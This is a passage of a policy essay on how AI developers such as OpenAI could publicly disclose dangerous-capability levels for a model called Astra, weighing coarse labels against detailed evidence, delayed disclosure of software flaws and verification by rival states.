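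The details of a software flaw need to stay secret only until its maker has fixed it and users have installed the update. The AI developer can then publish what its model did and let others check the claim. OpenAI says it has promptly reported its findings to those who maintain the affected software, so it could later publish much of the missing evidence about Astra. A description of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer, as does the design of a pit. For cybersecurity, an agreement could require developers to disclose a coarse level now and publish the details after a fixed period. For biology, it would probably need a small group of cleared inspectors.

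### How coarse should a public level be?

The best argument for broad levels is that a developer can announce them quickly. OpenAI published its August warning the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical. If the level had required a public list of broken products, OpenAI would have had to wait for the makers to fix them. A broad level can also commit a company to act before it knows exactly what its model can do. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

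As with the 500-gram threshold, a company can also consider once, in advance, what the words "Critical" or "CB-2" would reveal.

However, a level defined without numbers is hard to prove wrong. The developer decides what "many" or "novel" means, can change the wording, and has a commercial interest in the result. A single label also hides how close a model is to the threshold. On four tests that OpenAI uses as signs of its Critical level for biology, Astra scored below every threshold, but by different margins. It scored 0.528 on one test and 0.40 on another, both with a threshold of 0.6. Anyone told only that Astra was "below Critical" could not see this difference or plan for the next model.

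Developers could answer much of this criticism by stating which version of the model they tested, how many attempts it had, and how they counted refusals and cheating. OpenAI's system card already gives many of these details, and they would help an attacker much less than the name of an unpatched product. These details would not be enough for a rival state, which would still have to trust that the developer ran the tests as described. It might accept a demonstrated exploit as evidence that a model has reached Critical, but it would have much less reason to accept "not CB-2" from an enclave that showed only a green light.
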